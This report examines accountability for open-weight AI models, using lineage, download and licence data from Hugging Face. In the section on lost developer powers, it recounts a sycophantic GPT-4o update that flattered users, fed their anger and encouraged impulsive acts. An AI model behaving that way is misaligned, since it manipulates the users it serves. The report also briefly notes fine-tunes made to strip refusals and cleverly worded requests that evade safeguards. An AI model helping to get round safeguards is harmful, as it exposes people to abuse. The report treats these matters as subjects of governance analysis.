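# Accountability for open-weight AI models when the downstream actors are unknown

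## What changes for accountability when a model's weights are made public?

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is, in practical terms, a large file of numbers called weights. The weights hold what the model learned in training, when a program repeatedly adjusted them to improve the model's outputs on a huge number of examples. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model or change it. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (an API). Others put the file online for anyone to download. Models published this way are called open-weight models, and the organisation that trained and first published one is its original developer.

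Publishing a model's weights changes who can be held accountable for harm. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it has at least an account and a record of requests for each customer. Once it publishes the weights, it doesn't know who holds a copy, what they did to it or whom they gave it to. If someone uses an altered copy for fraud, the company and the courts may be unable to identify several of the people who contributed.

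"Open source" is usually the wrong term for models with public weights, though people often use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-weight" instead because most such releases leave out the training data and the software pipeline that produced the model. This omission matters much less for accountability than for rebuilding the model from scratch, since the weights alone are enough to run a model and alter it.

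Altering a model takes far less skill and computing power than making one. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the usual methods. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as text in a language the original handled badly. Other methods need no new data. A modifier can compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, or merge several models into one. The result is a derivative model, which can have derivatives of its own. A model's line of descent is called its lineage. Some derivatives are meant to do harm or to permit it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, the measures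 meant to stop a model from giving harmful help.

### What open weights are good for

A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sharing its patients' or clients' data. Speakers of a language that commercial developers neglect can fine-tune a model for it. Small firms and poorer countries can build on capabilities that a handful of companies would otherwise keep to themselves. A local copy also stays the same, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists this stability among the advantages of running a model locally. The same irreversibility that prevents a developer from recalling a flawed model also prevents it from withdrawing a good one while a researcher is halfway through a study.

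Publishing a model's weights makes the original developer easier to check, although it also makes downstream actors harder to find. Researchers who have the weights can test the developer's claims against what the model does, and some work on the internal mechanisms of models is impossible without them. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier.

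Tse and colleagues list most of these benefits, but they have an interest in open models because Z.AI, which wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes them. NTIA, which has no model to promote, listed much the same benefits. In July 2024 it concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights or permanently ruling out restrictions.

### One model's path from developer to user

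OpenAI, the original developer in this example, published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 under a standard permissive software licence (Apache 2.0) and a usage policy. Hugging Face, a website that stores and distributes model files, is a host. The rest of this path is invented, but each step is ordinary.

A modifier downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and uploads the result under a pseudonym. A second modifier merges the altered model with another one, compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, and posts it without saying where it came from. A small company, the deployer, finds the file and builds a customer-service chatbot on it. Finally, a user generates text that harms someone. The user might be a customer of the chatbot or a fraudster running the file at home.

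Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, maps nearly the same set of actors and warns against treating them as a linear sequence. Steps can repeat, run in parallel or be skipped, and one company may fill several roles. With a closed model, a single company often fills most of them, which makes it easier to determine who is responsible.

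The cost of hardware somewhat limits who can run an open-weight model. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, gpt-oss-120b runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum for Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B at eight such processors, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Most people who want to run a model that size will have to rent the hardware, which means opening an account with a provider. But the same researchers note that a reduced version of DeepSeek R1 runs on a personal computer, so people can run smaller derivatives like it without such an account.

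### Four requirements, and where each one fails

The standard definition of accountability comes from political science. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct; the forum can ask questions and pass judgement; the actor may face consequences. Bovens counted the possibility of consequences as part of the definition, because without it the actor is merely handing over information. Applied to harm done with an AI model, this comes down to four requirements:

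1. a duty to do something or refrain from it;
2. an identifiable party who owes the duty;
3. evidence that the party breached it;
4. a remedy that reaches that party, such as damages, a fine or the loss of access.

For the original developer, the difficulty is establishing what legal duty it had. OpenAI is easy to identify, and a court can collect damages from it. But OpenAI did not write the fraudulent message in the example, and the model that generated it differs from the one OpenAI published. An investigator can establish how the company behaved before release, but whether that conduct breached a duty depends on what the company owed to strangers at the time.

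The host is also easy to find, and it can delete a file or close an account, but only on its own platform. Partnership on AI observes that a host's enforcement depends on user logins, so it works better on the people who upload models than on the people who download them.

The people who modify the model, by contrast, are unidentified, even though their violation may be clear. The usage policy may plainly forbid what they did, and anyone may be able to download the altered model and confirm that it complies with requests the original refused. Without an identified person, the remedy also fails, because closing a pseudonymous account delays its owner by only a few minutes and leaves every existing copy in place.

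A company that sells a chatbot has customers, so someone can usually name it, but evidence of where a fault arose may be missing. If the second party to modify the model didn't pass on the record of its origins, the company can't tell whose work it is running, and an injured customer can't show whether the fault arose in the company's own product or two steps upstream. If the deployer is also anonymous, as the operator of a scam site would be, the injured person can't identify the deployer or obtain a remedy either.

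A fraudster running the model at home has the clearest duty of anyone in the chain, because fraud was illegal before language models existed. But no provider holds a log of the requests. Tse and colleagues state that developers who release weights lose the ability to attribute particular misuse to a source. Investigators have to start from evidence of the harm, such as bank transfers or message headers, and can learn little from the model.

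The people with the clearest duties are therefore the hardest to find, while the duties of organisations that are easy to find are much more debatable.

### The powers a developer gives up

While a developer hosts its own model, every request passes through machines it controls. It can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, screen requests and answers with filters, suspend an account, patch the model for everyone at once, or withdraw it. Casper and colleagues go through these powers and find that none survives publication in a dependable form. A user with the weights can simply switch off an external filter. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company conceded the point about its own release: attackers could fine-tune the refusals away "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". (OpenAI had simulated such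 an attack before it published.)

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up three powers that closely match what accountability requires. Customer checks help identify the responsible party, monitoring provides evidence, and suspending access is a remedy.

OpenAI's response to a faulty update in April 2025 shows how a developer can correct a model it hosts. The company had updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before a conversation starts. On Monday they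 began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI fixed the problem in less than a week and did not have to trace any users to do so.

OpenAI's checks before launch had failed. Automated evaluations and a small user trial looked good, and the company launched the model even though a few expert testers had reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI made up for this mistake by using powers it still held after release.

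Casper and colleagues compare this episode with what OpenAI could do about a similar flaw in gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. They do not allege that it has one. OpenAI could publish a corrected model and ask Hugging Face to remove the old one. But OpenAI does not serve gpt-oss through ChatGPT or its own API, so it could not switch users to the corrected model itself. Each hosting company and each owner of a copy would decide separately whether to change, and people exploiting the flaw would have every reason not to. Removing a model from one website does little in any case, because people can share copies in other ways. NTIA recounts that the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central distributor whom anyone could ask to stop.

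Hosting a model gives less control over its use than it might appear to. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, found that providers of hosted AI services typically made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended. Users also get around hosted models' safeguards with cleverly worded requests. Hosted and open-weight models therefore differ by degree in how closely their use is monitored, and the difference depends on how much effort the host makes. However, publishing the weights permanently removes the developer's power to withdraw the model, which the developer of a hosted model always has.

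### From many hands to unknown hands

In 1996, long before open-weight models existed, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. When dozens of people contribute to a system that injures someone, it may be impossible to say whose fault it was. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the argument. Developers now reuse whole trained models as well as code, and each reused model is itself the work of many people, so the number of contributors may have no definite limit.

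Cobbe and colleagues extended the problem of accountability from single organisations to chains of organisations that supply each other with AI services. A company in the chain may know little about firms even one or two steps away. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk isn't shared along the chain: firms keep it confidential, they don't realise they have created a risk, or the risk arises only when their products interact. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

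That is sensible where the actors can be identified. In the chains that Cobbe and colleagues studied, data passes continually between the firms, and contracts and bills connect them. An investigator may struggle to work out who did what but can at least draw up a list of suspects. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, however, they can run them without any further contact with the developer. An expert might establish exactly how a model was modified and still have no idea who modified it. The list of suspects can also keep growing, because new people can modify any copy years after release. A fair division of responsibility could assign most of the blame to someone known only by a pseudonym, in which case the victim would receive no compensation.

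Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful about reused models. They call tracing harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". They are probably right about components that come with records, but if two strangers merged a model and stripped its history, somebody who traced the file would still have to connect it to a person.

The older ways around the problem do not carry over well to open-weight models. Bovens described four that forums use with large public organisations: hold the organisation itself to account, hold its head to account for everyone below, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by personal contribution. All four assume an organisation with known members. The people who modify and run an open-weight model do not form an organisation, and nobody heads them. The original developer comes closest to being a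 head, but it lacks the authority of a minister whom parliament holds responsible for an entire ministry. A minister can give civil servants orders and discipline them afterwards, while OpenAI can do neither to a stranger with a copy of gpt-oss-120b.

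## How many models are built on open weights, and by whom?

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. Most of what is known about derivative models comes from this site, because it is the largest public store of model files and lets researchers collect its records. The site held 2.43 million models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's summer report.

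Nobody can say exactly how many of the three million are derivatives, because uploaders decide whether to name a model's parent. The best counts are for Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes the summer report's figures of 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 180 to 210 new ones a day. Another Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), reports that the number had passed 170,000 by the end of November. To check what people make from its models, Alibaba would have to examine about 200 new derivatives a day, and it would still miss every one whose maker keeps it private or doesn't mention Qwen.

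By summer 2026, 85.6% of the models on the site had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, 华尔街见闻 reports. That 1.5% is about 44,000 models, and a host could plausibly give that many some attention. But popularity is a poor guide to danger, because a fraudster needs only one copy of one model and might well prefer one that nobody else has noticed.

### Where the downloads go

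*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of downloads. Four of the researchers work at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. They also excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the site but removed only 2.4% of the downloads. From these they took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 different models in all, and paid annotators to look up what each one came from and how its makers had trained it.

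Those 2,875 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), gives the same percentage for the top 200 models, which would mean far greater concentration. The company seems to have omitted the words "of each week" from its summary of the study.

Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together took 40% to 60% of downloads. Thousands of hobbyists then began adapting Stable Diffusion, a new image generator with public weights, to particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty grew from about 20% to more than half. Longpre and colleagues also tracked market concentration using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each competitor's market share. A monopoly scores 1, and a hundred equal competitors score 0.01. The index fell sharply until 2024 and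 began to rise again in 2025, as two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, reached 14% of recent downloads.

### IBM's Granite 3.1 and its 146 derivatives

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face. A record can include a tag that names the model's parent and the method used to produce the child. They linked each child to its parent to draw family trees, each with an original model at its root. Unlike download totals, these trees show which models were built from which.

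One of these trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and includes 146 derivatives. Eighteen of them were made directly from the original. Thirteen of these are compressed copies, which should behave much like IBM's model, and the other five are fine-tunes, which may behave quite differently. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own, and these lines extend the tree to five generations.

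Of the 146 derivatives, 128 descend from IBM's model through one of two fine-tunes. If either fine-tuner weakened a safeguard, deliberately or by accident, the change could have spread to a large part of the family without IBM having any say. Laufer and colleagues found much longer lineages elsewhere, some running to nearly 40 generations.

Besides compressed copies and fine-tunes, modifiers make adapters and merges. An adapter is a small file of extra weights. The modifier trains only these weights, so the adapter works only when loaded with its parent model. A merge has several parents. Merges are still fairly rare, but Laufer and colleagues suggest that if they become popular, nearly every model on the site could end up in one connected network. A person harmed by a model in such a network might find dozens of original developers upstream of it.

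The mix of derivative types differs a lot between model families. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on Hugging Face, lists 134,553 derivatives of Qwen, of which 70% are adapters, 21% fine-tunes and 7% compressed copies. Of the 38,818 derivatives of Meta's models, more than half are fine-tunes. The type affects how easily a derivative can be traced to its parent model. An adapter doesn't work without its parent, so the parent is hard to hide while the adapter remains a separate file. A fine-tune runs on its own, and its maker can leave the parent's name out.

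Laufer and colleagues borrowed a question from evolutionary biology and asked which traits models inherit from their parents. They compared the text of the models' records, not the weights, so the "traits" are things like the listed languages, the task and the licence. Siblings, or models modified from the same parent, resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. If modifiers changed these traits at random, the reverse would be true on average, so the finding implies that different modifiers tend to make the same changes. For instance, they narrow a multilingual model to English, and they often attach a looser licence than the parent had.

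People who modify models also tend to document them less. Every model on Hugging Face can have a model card, a page that describes its uses, limits and risks. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. An investigator working backwards from a late derivative will often have very little documentation to start with.

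### Who the modifiers are

A few large companies publish most of the famous models, but the accounts behind the rest number in the hundreds of thousands. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, counted 1,122,334 models from 247,838 authors up to December 2024, or between four and five models each. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues annotated, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individual users rose from 17% to 39%. Universities, non-profit organisations and online communities made up most of the remainder. (These shares cover original models as well as derivatives.)

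Some modifiers are large companies. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new models in the first seven months of 2026, many of them adapted to the company's own hardware. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the very large open models American organisations released in the same period were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. In these cases a court could at least identify both the original developer and the modifier, although they would be in different countries.

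The modifiers with the widest reach are repackagers. These groups compress a popular model or convert it to another format, then publish the result for people who use a particular program or chip. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the repackager lmstudio-community accounted for 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek or any other developer. Together with two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, it accounted for over 22%. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may well have downloaded it from one of these groups without ever visiting the original developer's page. Repackagers are important for accountability because they have recognisable names and because a mistake or malicious change in one of their files would reach many people.

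Repackaging also makes it hard to say whose model someone has downloaded. If a person downloads lmstudio-community's copy of a Qwen model, a researcher can credit the download to lmstudio-community or to Alibaba. This choice may explain part of why estimates of China's share of downloads differ so much. Longpre and colleagues' ranking, which lists repackagers separately, gives Chinese organisations 17.1% of recent downloads and American ones 15.8%. Hugging Face's spring report puts the Chinese share at 41%, and Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) put it at over 45%. The estimates also cover different periods and use different data, so none of them is definitive.

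OrangeMix, a set of anime image models, is at the other end of the scale. Choksi and colleagues examined it because it had kept an active community for unusually long. Its maker, known only as WarriorMama777, admits in the model card that many of the models merged to make it contain a leaked model whose training images some people might consider illegal. A disclaimer makes users responsible for any explicit images they produce. The maker of a popular model can therefore describe its doubtful origins in public and stay pseudonymous. Miqu 1 70b, which also had a lasting community, was a leaked Mistral AI model that an individual had uploaded without any licence.

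Many modifiers have no country on record, because Longpre and colleagues assigned countries only to organisations, to protect individuals' privacy. Unaffiliated users took 33.8% of downloads of recent models, and online or international groups without a national base took another 23.8%, which together is more than half. Some of these people would be easy to locate, since many hobbyists publish under their real names, but a regulator could not tell from this data which country's law applies to them.

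Publishers on Hugging Face can put a model behind a gate, which usually requires users to agree to share their username and email address. Gated models account for only about 3.6% of downloads, and people can get around the gates. Choksi and colleagues found that when Meta turned people away from Llama 3, other users in the discussion threads pointed them to copies that someone had uploaded elsewhere on the site. Meta's list of approved users therefore leaves out an unknown number of people who have the model.

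Even a modifier with a known name may be hard to reach later. Choksi and colleagues found that only 8.5% of models had any comments or proposed changes on their pages, and that this activity lasted about six weeks on average. Users of Apple's MLX software, for example, focus on each new release and then move on to the next. People can keep using a model long after activity on its page stops, so someone who reports a problem a year after release may get no reply.

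### Missing and unverified parents

All the family trees depend on what uploaders choose to record. Laufer and colleagues counted only parents that someone had logged on Hugging Face, and they acknowledge that many related models have no such link. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same records to study models that handle both images and text. About 60% of them list no parent. Some of these are new models and others are derivatives whose makers didn't list one, but there is no way to tell which from the records. Cebrian warns that missing entries can make the share of new models look larger than it is.

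Merges are particularly hard to count and trace. The merge column in *hf derivatives monthly* is zero for all twenty organisations listed. Yet Cebrian found 11,594 recorded merge links from text-generating models alone, so the zeros must come from how the dataset was built. The 2026 revision of *Economies of Open Intelligence* traces downloads back to original developers, but when a model lists several parents, it follows only the first. A developer whose model is listed second gets no credit, and an investigator who used the same rule to decide whom to question would miss that developer.

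False records could be worse than missing ones, because they would lead an investigator to the wrong company. Nobody has measured how common they are on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues' annotators checked model cards, code repositories and papers, which probably caught some omissions, but most of those documents come from the people who upload the models. None of these studies compared the weights of a supposed parent and child, so if an uploader named the wrong parent, the error most likely went into the data.

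Even honest counts vary with the definition. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. In August Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, which The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes is about twice the 151,448 in Hugging Face's report. Alibaba may be using a looser definition or counting models on other sites, including ModelScope, which it runs. An article from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, supports the second explanation, since it describes the smaller number as the total "on Hugging Face alone".

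### Why downloads do not measure use

The revised *Economies of Open Intelligence* warns against treating a model's downloads as a measure of deployment. Downloads can understate or overstate the number of users. If a company downloads a model once, copies it to its own servers and offers a chatbot to a million customers, the count rises by one. A test server that fetches the same model every morning adds 365 downloads a year but has no users.

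Automatic downloads are common enough to distort the rankings. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests repeatedly download OPT-125M, a small, old model that few people use. To reduce the problem, they counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. This makes sense for measuring popularity but is less suited to measuring exposure to harm, because the figures leave out a scam site that still runs a two-year-old model. In the revision, they also tried a six-month limit and no limit. The broad trend in concentration stayed the same, although old models counted for much more without a limit.

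Download totals can vary greatly with the counting rule. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models over five years. The Next Web cites a Hugging Face count of 2.045 billion for Qwen alone in little more than half of 2026. Growth partly explains how Qwen came so close to the five-year total, but the five-year study also used a stricter measure than the download figures on the public site. Alibaba itself claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026).

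Counts from Hugging Face also omit models that aren't public on the site. The download history excludes models that their owners had deleted or made private by the time the researchers collected the data. This is a serious gap for anyone studying misuse, because a modifier who expects trouble has a good reason to delete the page, and copies that people already have keep working. The counts also miss files shared through other hosts, file-sharing networks or USB sticks, and models that people fine-tune at home and never upload. Someone who plans to commit a crime with a model probably has a good reason not to upload it.

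Outsiders can count very little once a model is running on a private machine. Researchers can scan the internet for model servers that accept connections from strangers, and so find some deployments that no download log would reveal. These scans miss laptops without a public connection and servers behind a company's firewall. When a scan does find a server, it yields a network address, which someone still has to link to a person.

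## Do the developer's terms of use survive as a model is modified and passed on?

A developer that doesn't know who is running its model can still publish rules for using it, usually in a licence and an acceptable-use policy. The licence lets people copy, change and redistribute the model, often on conditions, and the policy lists forbidden uses, such as fraud or weapons development. Neither document constrains someone who gets the model third-hand unless its terms reach that person and legally bind them.

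### How a licence is meant to bind strangers

Copyright lets a licence bind people the developer has never met. Nobody may copy a copyrighted work without permission, so the owner can attach conditions to that permission and treat anyone who breaks them as an infringer. A contract, by contrast, binds only the people who agreed to it.

Ordinary open-source licences use copyright this way but don't limit what people do with the software. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, several of whom belonged to the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) initiative, proposed licences that do. These are called behavioural-use licences, or RAIL licences after the initiative. The researchers saw them as a middle way for developers who wanted to share a model but not for every purpose.

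Their paper includes a sample licence. Anyone who uses the software accepts the licence by doing so, and anyone who redistributes the software must include a complete copy of the licence. Each recipient promises that neither they nor any third party under their control will put the software, or anything derived from it, to a forbidden use, such as faking a person's voice to damage their reputation. If someone breaks this promise, the developer may end the licence and demand that every copy be returned or destroyed. A modifier who passes the model on makes no promise about what independent recipients will do, so the restriction applies to the next person only if the licence text is passed on with the model.

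Contractor and colleagues themselves had doubts about enforcement. A developer may be unable to detect a violation, and a volunteer who does detect one can hardly afford to sue a large corporation. They put more hope in companies' own lawyers, who check licences before the company adopts software. That check might restrain the small company with the chatbot in the earlier example, but not a fraudster, who has no legal department to carry it out.

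*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a lawyer's critique of one later licence of this type, describes a possible stronger version. It would clearly require modifiers to bind their own users to the terms, enforce the terms against them and report suspected violations up the licensing chain. It would also let people harmed by a forbidden use enforce the terms. This last change would matter most for accountability, because a fraud victim has a much better reason to sue than a developer who gave the model away.

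Meta adopted the same approach for its Llama models. Their licence incorporates an acceptable-use policy, so that breaking the policy also breaks the licence.

### What permissive licences leave out

Many other developers use permissive licences written for ordinary software, most commonly Apache 2.0. Section 2 of that licence lets everyone copy, modify and distribute the work for any purpose. Section 4 requires redistributors, among other things, to include the licence and mark changed files. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that these terms leave no legal room for restrictions on use. Apache 2.0 omits such restrictions deliberately. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, rejects any that discriminate against a field of activity, for example by banning military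 use.

Some developers publish a usage policy alongside a permissive licence, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Chae and colleagues think the licence often overrides such a policy. If they are right, someone who removes the model's refusals may violate the usage policy without breaking any rule OpenAI could enforce in court.

Chae and colleagues also checked the licences of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

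- 61.4% had permissive licences.
- 17.8% had custom licences that include use restrictions, such as Llama's.
- 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy that their model cards mention.
- 15% had no explicit licence.

The few remaining models have partly restrictive licences. Alibaba's Qwen models, 19.2% of the 500, are in the permissive group. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither their model cards nor their licences mention it, so Chae and colleagues counted them as having none. Almost four in five of the leading models therefore display no use policy even before anyone modifies them.

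Use restrictions are rarer still across the whole site. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models and found licences for almost 650,000. It reports that 12.1% had behavioural-use licences and 61.5% had open-source ones. These must be shares of the licensed models, since only about 38% of all the models had a licence. Developers therefore tried to limit the use of roughly 79,000 models.

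### How quickly the restrictions disappear

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to these restrictions as people build on the models. In October 2025 they collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face. From tags and model cards, they extracted 1,033,781 links between a parent model and a derivative.

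They then searched the licences for restrictions on use, using a program that looked for phrases such as "must not" close to words such as "malware". If a repository named a well-known licence without including the text, the program used the standard text. On a test set of 200 licences, it found 81 of the 89 that restricted use and wrongly flagged three of the other 111. The search found 1,916 original models with restrictions, which had 133,812 derivatives within ten steps.

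The share of derivatives that still display a restriction halves about every 1.31 steps. After *h* steps, the share is

retention = 2^(−*h*/1.31)

A curve fitted to the data puts the share of models whose pages still state the original's restriction at 59% after one step (an exponent of −0.76), 35% after two and 20% after three. The real shares will be a little different, but the curve fits closely (R² = 0.98). A company that picks up a model two steps from a restricted original therefore has only about a one-in-three chance of finding the restriction on the model's page, and if it doesn't, it could break the original developer's terms in good faith.

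A missing notice doesn't cancel the original terms, as Xu and colleagues point out. They therefore also asked how often an outsider could work out from public records which terms apply, and sorted the derivatives into four audit states:

- Decidable: the public record is enough to settle the question.
- Inconsistent: the model has a permissive licence but descends from one whose OpenRAIL licence should have carried over.
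- Undecidable because of missing evidence: the model has no recognisable licence of its own.
- Undecidable because of ambiguity: the model has a licence, but one of its ancestors doesn't, or it merges restricted and permissive parents and the record doesn't show how to reconcile them.

The auditable share includes both decidable and inconsistent models. It is 0.38 after one step, rises above 0.5 at some points between steps two and four, then falls to 0.26 at step six and 0.09 at step seven.

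The auditable share and the retention figures measure different things. If someone fine-tunes a Llama model and labels the result with the permissive MIT licence, the restriction is no longer visible. The model can still count as decidable under the study's rules, because only OpenRAIL licences trigger the "inconsistent" label. Conversely, a model can display its restriction and still be undecidable because one of its ancestors has no licence. "Auditable" therefore doesn't mean that anyone has complied with the terms.

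Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the step at which the auditable share drops to 20% or less, and put it at seven steps. However, 62% of direct derivatives are already undecidable, so with a threshold of 40% the horizon would be a single step. The first few generations also contain the most models, so gaps there affect many more people than the drop at step seven.

Missing licences account for most of the loss. Modifiers sometimes replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one, but this seems uncommon among merges. It happened in 6.6% of merges that combined restricted and unrestricted parents, and in 4.5% of those with only restricted parents. Adjusting for other differences left a gap of two to three percentage points, but the groups still differed in age, which might explain some of it.

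### Why Python packages keep better records

Xu and colleagues tested whether all open software has this problem by examining the Python Package Index, a public store of Python code. They scored each package's licence from 0 for a permissive one to 1 for the GPL, which requires people who distribute modified versions to keep the same terms. They then followed chains of packages that depend on GPL packages. The average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, but stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three steps instead of approaching zero.

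Xu and colleagues conclude that records are lost because of the way people reuse weights, not because of openness itself. This is plausible because a Python package lists the other packages it needs in a machine-readable file, and the installer wouldn't fetch them without that list, whereas a fine-tuned model runs even if its maker never mentions the parent model.

The comparison with Python packages is weaker evidence because Xu and colleagues dropped packages without a recognisable licence, whereas missing licences are the main cause of failure on Hugging Face. They also measured how strict the Python licences were, not whether an outsider could determine the terms. They acknowledge that the two measures differ and that Python packages rarely lack a licence. The study also covers only one site at one moment, so it can't show whether records are getting better or worse. It leaves out repositories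 with restricted access, probably including gated models, where one would expect the terms to be clearest.

### Inherited terms and compulsory declarations

Xu and colleagues simulated two rules that Hugging Face could use to fill in some of the missing licences. Under the first, a model without a licence inherits the strictest terms declared for any of its ancestors. A variant that applies only when the ancestors' terms agree gave almost the same results. Under the second, every model selected for correction inherits terms if it can and otherwise receives a restrictive default, so none is left without declared terms.

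Average governance horizon, in steps from the original model:

| Share of missing licences corrected | Inherited terms | Compulsory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | over 30 | over 30 |

Correcting only some of the missing licences achieves little, because one ancestor without a licence makes the terms of every model derived from it ambiguous. If a model has four such ancestors and the host independently corrects each with a probability of one half, the host corrects all four only one time in sixteen.

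Inheritance also fails where a family of models has no stated terms at any point, because its descendants have nothing to inherit, however strictly the host applies the rule. All the derivatives in the simulation descend from at least one restricted model, so these unlicensed families must enter through another parent, for instance in a merge. The merged model may carry clear terms from one parent, but the terms from the other remain unknown, both for that model and for everything built on it. Compulsory declaration removes this gap. At full enforcement, inheritance also pushes the horizon beyond 30 steps, presumably because too few derivatives have unlicensed families in their ancestry to bring the auditable share down to 20%.

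The figure of 19.8 steps overstates how well compulsory declaration works. Individual runs of the simulation ranged from 8 to more than 30, and the point estimate was only 9. The simulation also counts a model as settled once it has a label, even if the label is a default that no developer chose. Real uploaders could declare whatever was convenient. A host may be able to compel a declaration, but to verify it, the host would have to compare it with the model's actual descent.

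*On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting developers add restrictions or revoke a licence after release, provided that they act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to adapt. Everyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too. The paper gives the example of WizardLM 2, which Microsoft published under an Apache licence, then deleted because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then people had downloaded and reshared the model, and Microsoft couldn't withdraw the permission it had given them.

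But a revocation notice would depend on the same people who now fail to pass on the original terms. Gagnon and colleagues admit that it would be unlikely to reach every downstream licence. A company that did hear of it would at least have a legal reason to stop using a faulty model.

### Can a developer enforce the terms that survive?

Copyright may not cover model weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that courts could regard weights as purely functional and therefore unprotected, like a procedure. Chae and colleagues add that copyright requires a human author, but a training program sets the weights. They found no settled precedent either way.

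Without copyright, the developer would have to rely mainly on contract law, which requires the user to have agreed to the terms. A contract claim is much stronger against someone who clicked "accept" before downloading a model than against someone who found a copy elsewhere with the terms removed. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms shown only through a link unless the user had notice of them. The terms might be unenforceable even against a user who agreed, because federal copyright law can override state contract claims used to control uncopyrightable material. Henderson and Lemley think that other statutes, such as the anti-hacking statute, would help developers only a little.

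The researchers responsible for the best-known breach of a model's terms put their names to their work. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's*, that six Chinese researchers had used a Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

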